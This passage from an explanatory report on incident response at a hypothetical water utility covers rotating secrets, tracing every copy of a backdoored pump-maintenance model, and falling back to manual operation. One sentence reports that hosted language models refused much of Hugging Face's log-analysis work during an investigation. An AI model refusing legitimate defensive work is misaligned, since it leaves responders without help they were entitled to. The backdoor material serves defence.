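| A supplier logs in outside the agreed period | End the session | Whether to close all remote access |
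| Unusual traffic appears on the historian link | Close the link, if tests show that the pumps run normally without it | When to reopen it |
| A controller's program changes unexpectedly | Sound an alarm | Whether to run the pumps by hand or stop them |

A full shutdown is sometimes right. CISA gives the example of an intruder in a safety network, the separate system that stops equipment before it hurts someone. A factory might then shut down and accept the financial loss, but a water utility has less freedom because stopping the supply can also harm people. If the intruder is on an engineering computer that isn't connected to anything, CISA suggests the owner may choose to keep working.

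Closing the historian link automatically is safe only if each side can run without the other. CISA recommends designing each part of the network to work on its own, but years of small changes may have undone that, for example if someone has moved an alarm display to an office server. The FBI suggests testing two protections on one essential service and repeating an everyday task after each test to see if it still works. Ashmere could close the link on a quiet weekday morning, with operators at the pumps, to see what stops working.

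### Which secrets to replace first

Suppose Ashmere learns that its gateway package was malicious. CERT-EU's advice after the Trivy attack was to replace every secret that the compromised program might have read, and not only the ones that somebody has misused. The order matters because a working old credential may let the intruder copy its replacement, as may have happened to Trivy's developers. This order would suit Ashmere:

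1. Disconnect the gateway server, but leave it switched on so that investigators can copy its memory and disk. Don't enter any new passwords on it.
2. From a clean computer, cancel the credentials that can create or approve others. These include cloud administrator keys, the build pipeline's tokens and the keys that sign logins.
3. Look for credentials that the intruder has added, such as a second key on an existing account, and cancel those too.
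4. Replace the passwords that lead toward the pumps. At Ashmere these are the ones for the historian copy, the nightly transfer and the jump host.
5. Replace everything else that the server could read, including passwords to staff and customer records.

The AI provider's key can be cancelled at any point after the server is offline. This takes a minute and stops only the planner's summaries, so there is no reason to wait.

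The keys that sign login tokens are easy to miss because nobody types them in. Systems use them to check that a token is genuine, so a thief who has a key can make new tokens even after everyone has changed their password. The FBI reports that ARTEX forged an administrator's token with keys that the owner hadn't replaced.

Investigators have to search for misuse from the day Ashmere installed the package, which may be well before the first alert. If they want a language model to help read the logs, they should have one ready on their own machines, because hosted models refused much of that work when Hugging Face tried to use them.

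All this goes much faster if Ashmere already has a list of its secrets, showing what each one gives access to, who can replace it and what stops working while it is being replaced. The list shouldn't contain the secrets themselves.

### How to find every copy of a bad model

If the pump model turns out to be malicious, deleting it from the inference server may not be enough. The loading software often keeps a hidden copy of each download. Other copies may be in backups, in container images or on the laptop of an engineer who tried the model. If Ashmere has a private mirror, it has to block the file there first, or the server may download the model again at the next restart.

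The engineer should search by the file's hash, not its name, because people rename files. But a hash search finds only exact copies. If somebody converted the model to another format or trained it further on Ashmere's own data, the new file has a different hash but may still contain the same backdoor. The engineer can find those versions only from records of how Ashmere made them. Suppliers may also have put the model in a finished product, so the utility has to ask them.

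CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. If a model is compromised, the inventory shows where its advice was used. If a planner skipped pump inspections because of that advice, mechanics need to inspect those pumps now, starting with the ones whose failure would affect the most people. The agencies also recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs, and those logs would show which forecasts to recheck.

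Investigators need one copy of the compromised model, stored offline and clearly labelled. They may later load it in isolation to find out what it did.

### How to run the plant without the model

CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to manual work or older automation, and they want the plant's emergency procedures to explain how to bypass a failed AI system. Ashmere's fallback is for the planner to return to inspections at fixed intervals and for mechanics to check the pumps with handheld vibration meters. This costs more, and some pumps may fail from faults a good model would have detected, but the water supply continues.

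It works only if Ashmere still has the old schedule and people who know how to use it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. After five years with the model, the utility might have fewer mechanics, and the newer ones might never have judged a worn bearing by its sound. Planning maintenance without the model for one week a year would show how much the staff still know.

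Recovery is much harder if the intruder reached the controllers. CISA recommends backups of each controller's program, its connections and its start-up values. The historian doesn't replace these backups, even if it stores some of the same data. To restore the programs, the utility also needs the manufacturer's software on site, with a valid licence. Before restarting a pump under automatic control, an engineer should compare the program in the controller with a backup made before the break-in.

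Until then, people have to run the pumps by hand, perhaps for weeks. If Ashmere has ten pumping stations and only four employees who can do that, it will need help from neighbouring utilities or retired staff. CISA recommends reviewing response plans every three months and testing them at least once a year. A useful test for Ashmere would include a night shift, when fewer of those four are likely to be at work.
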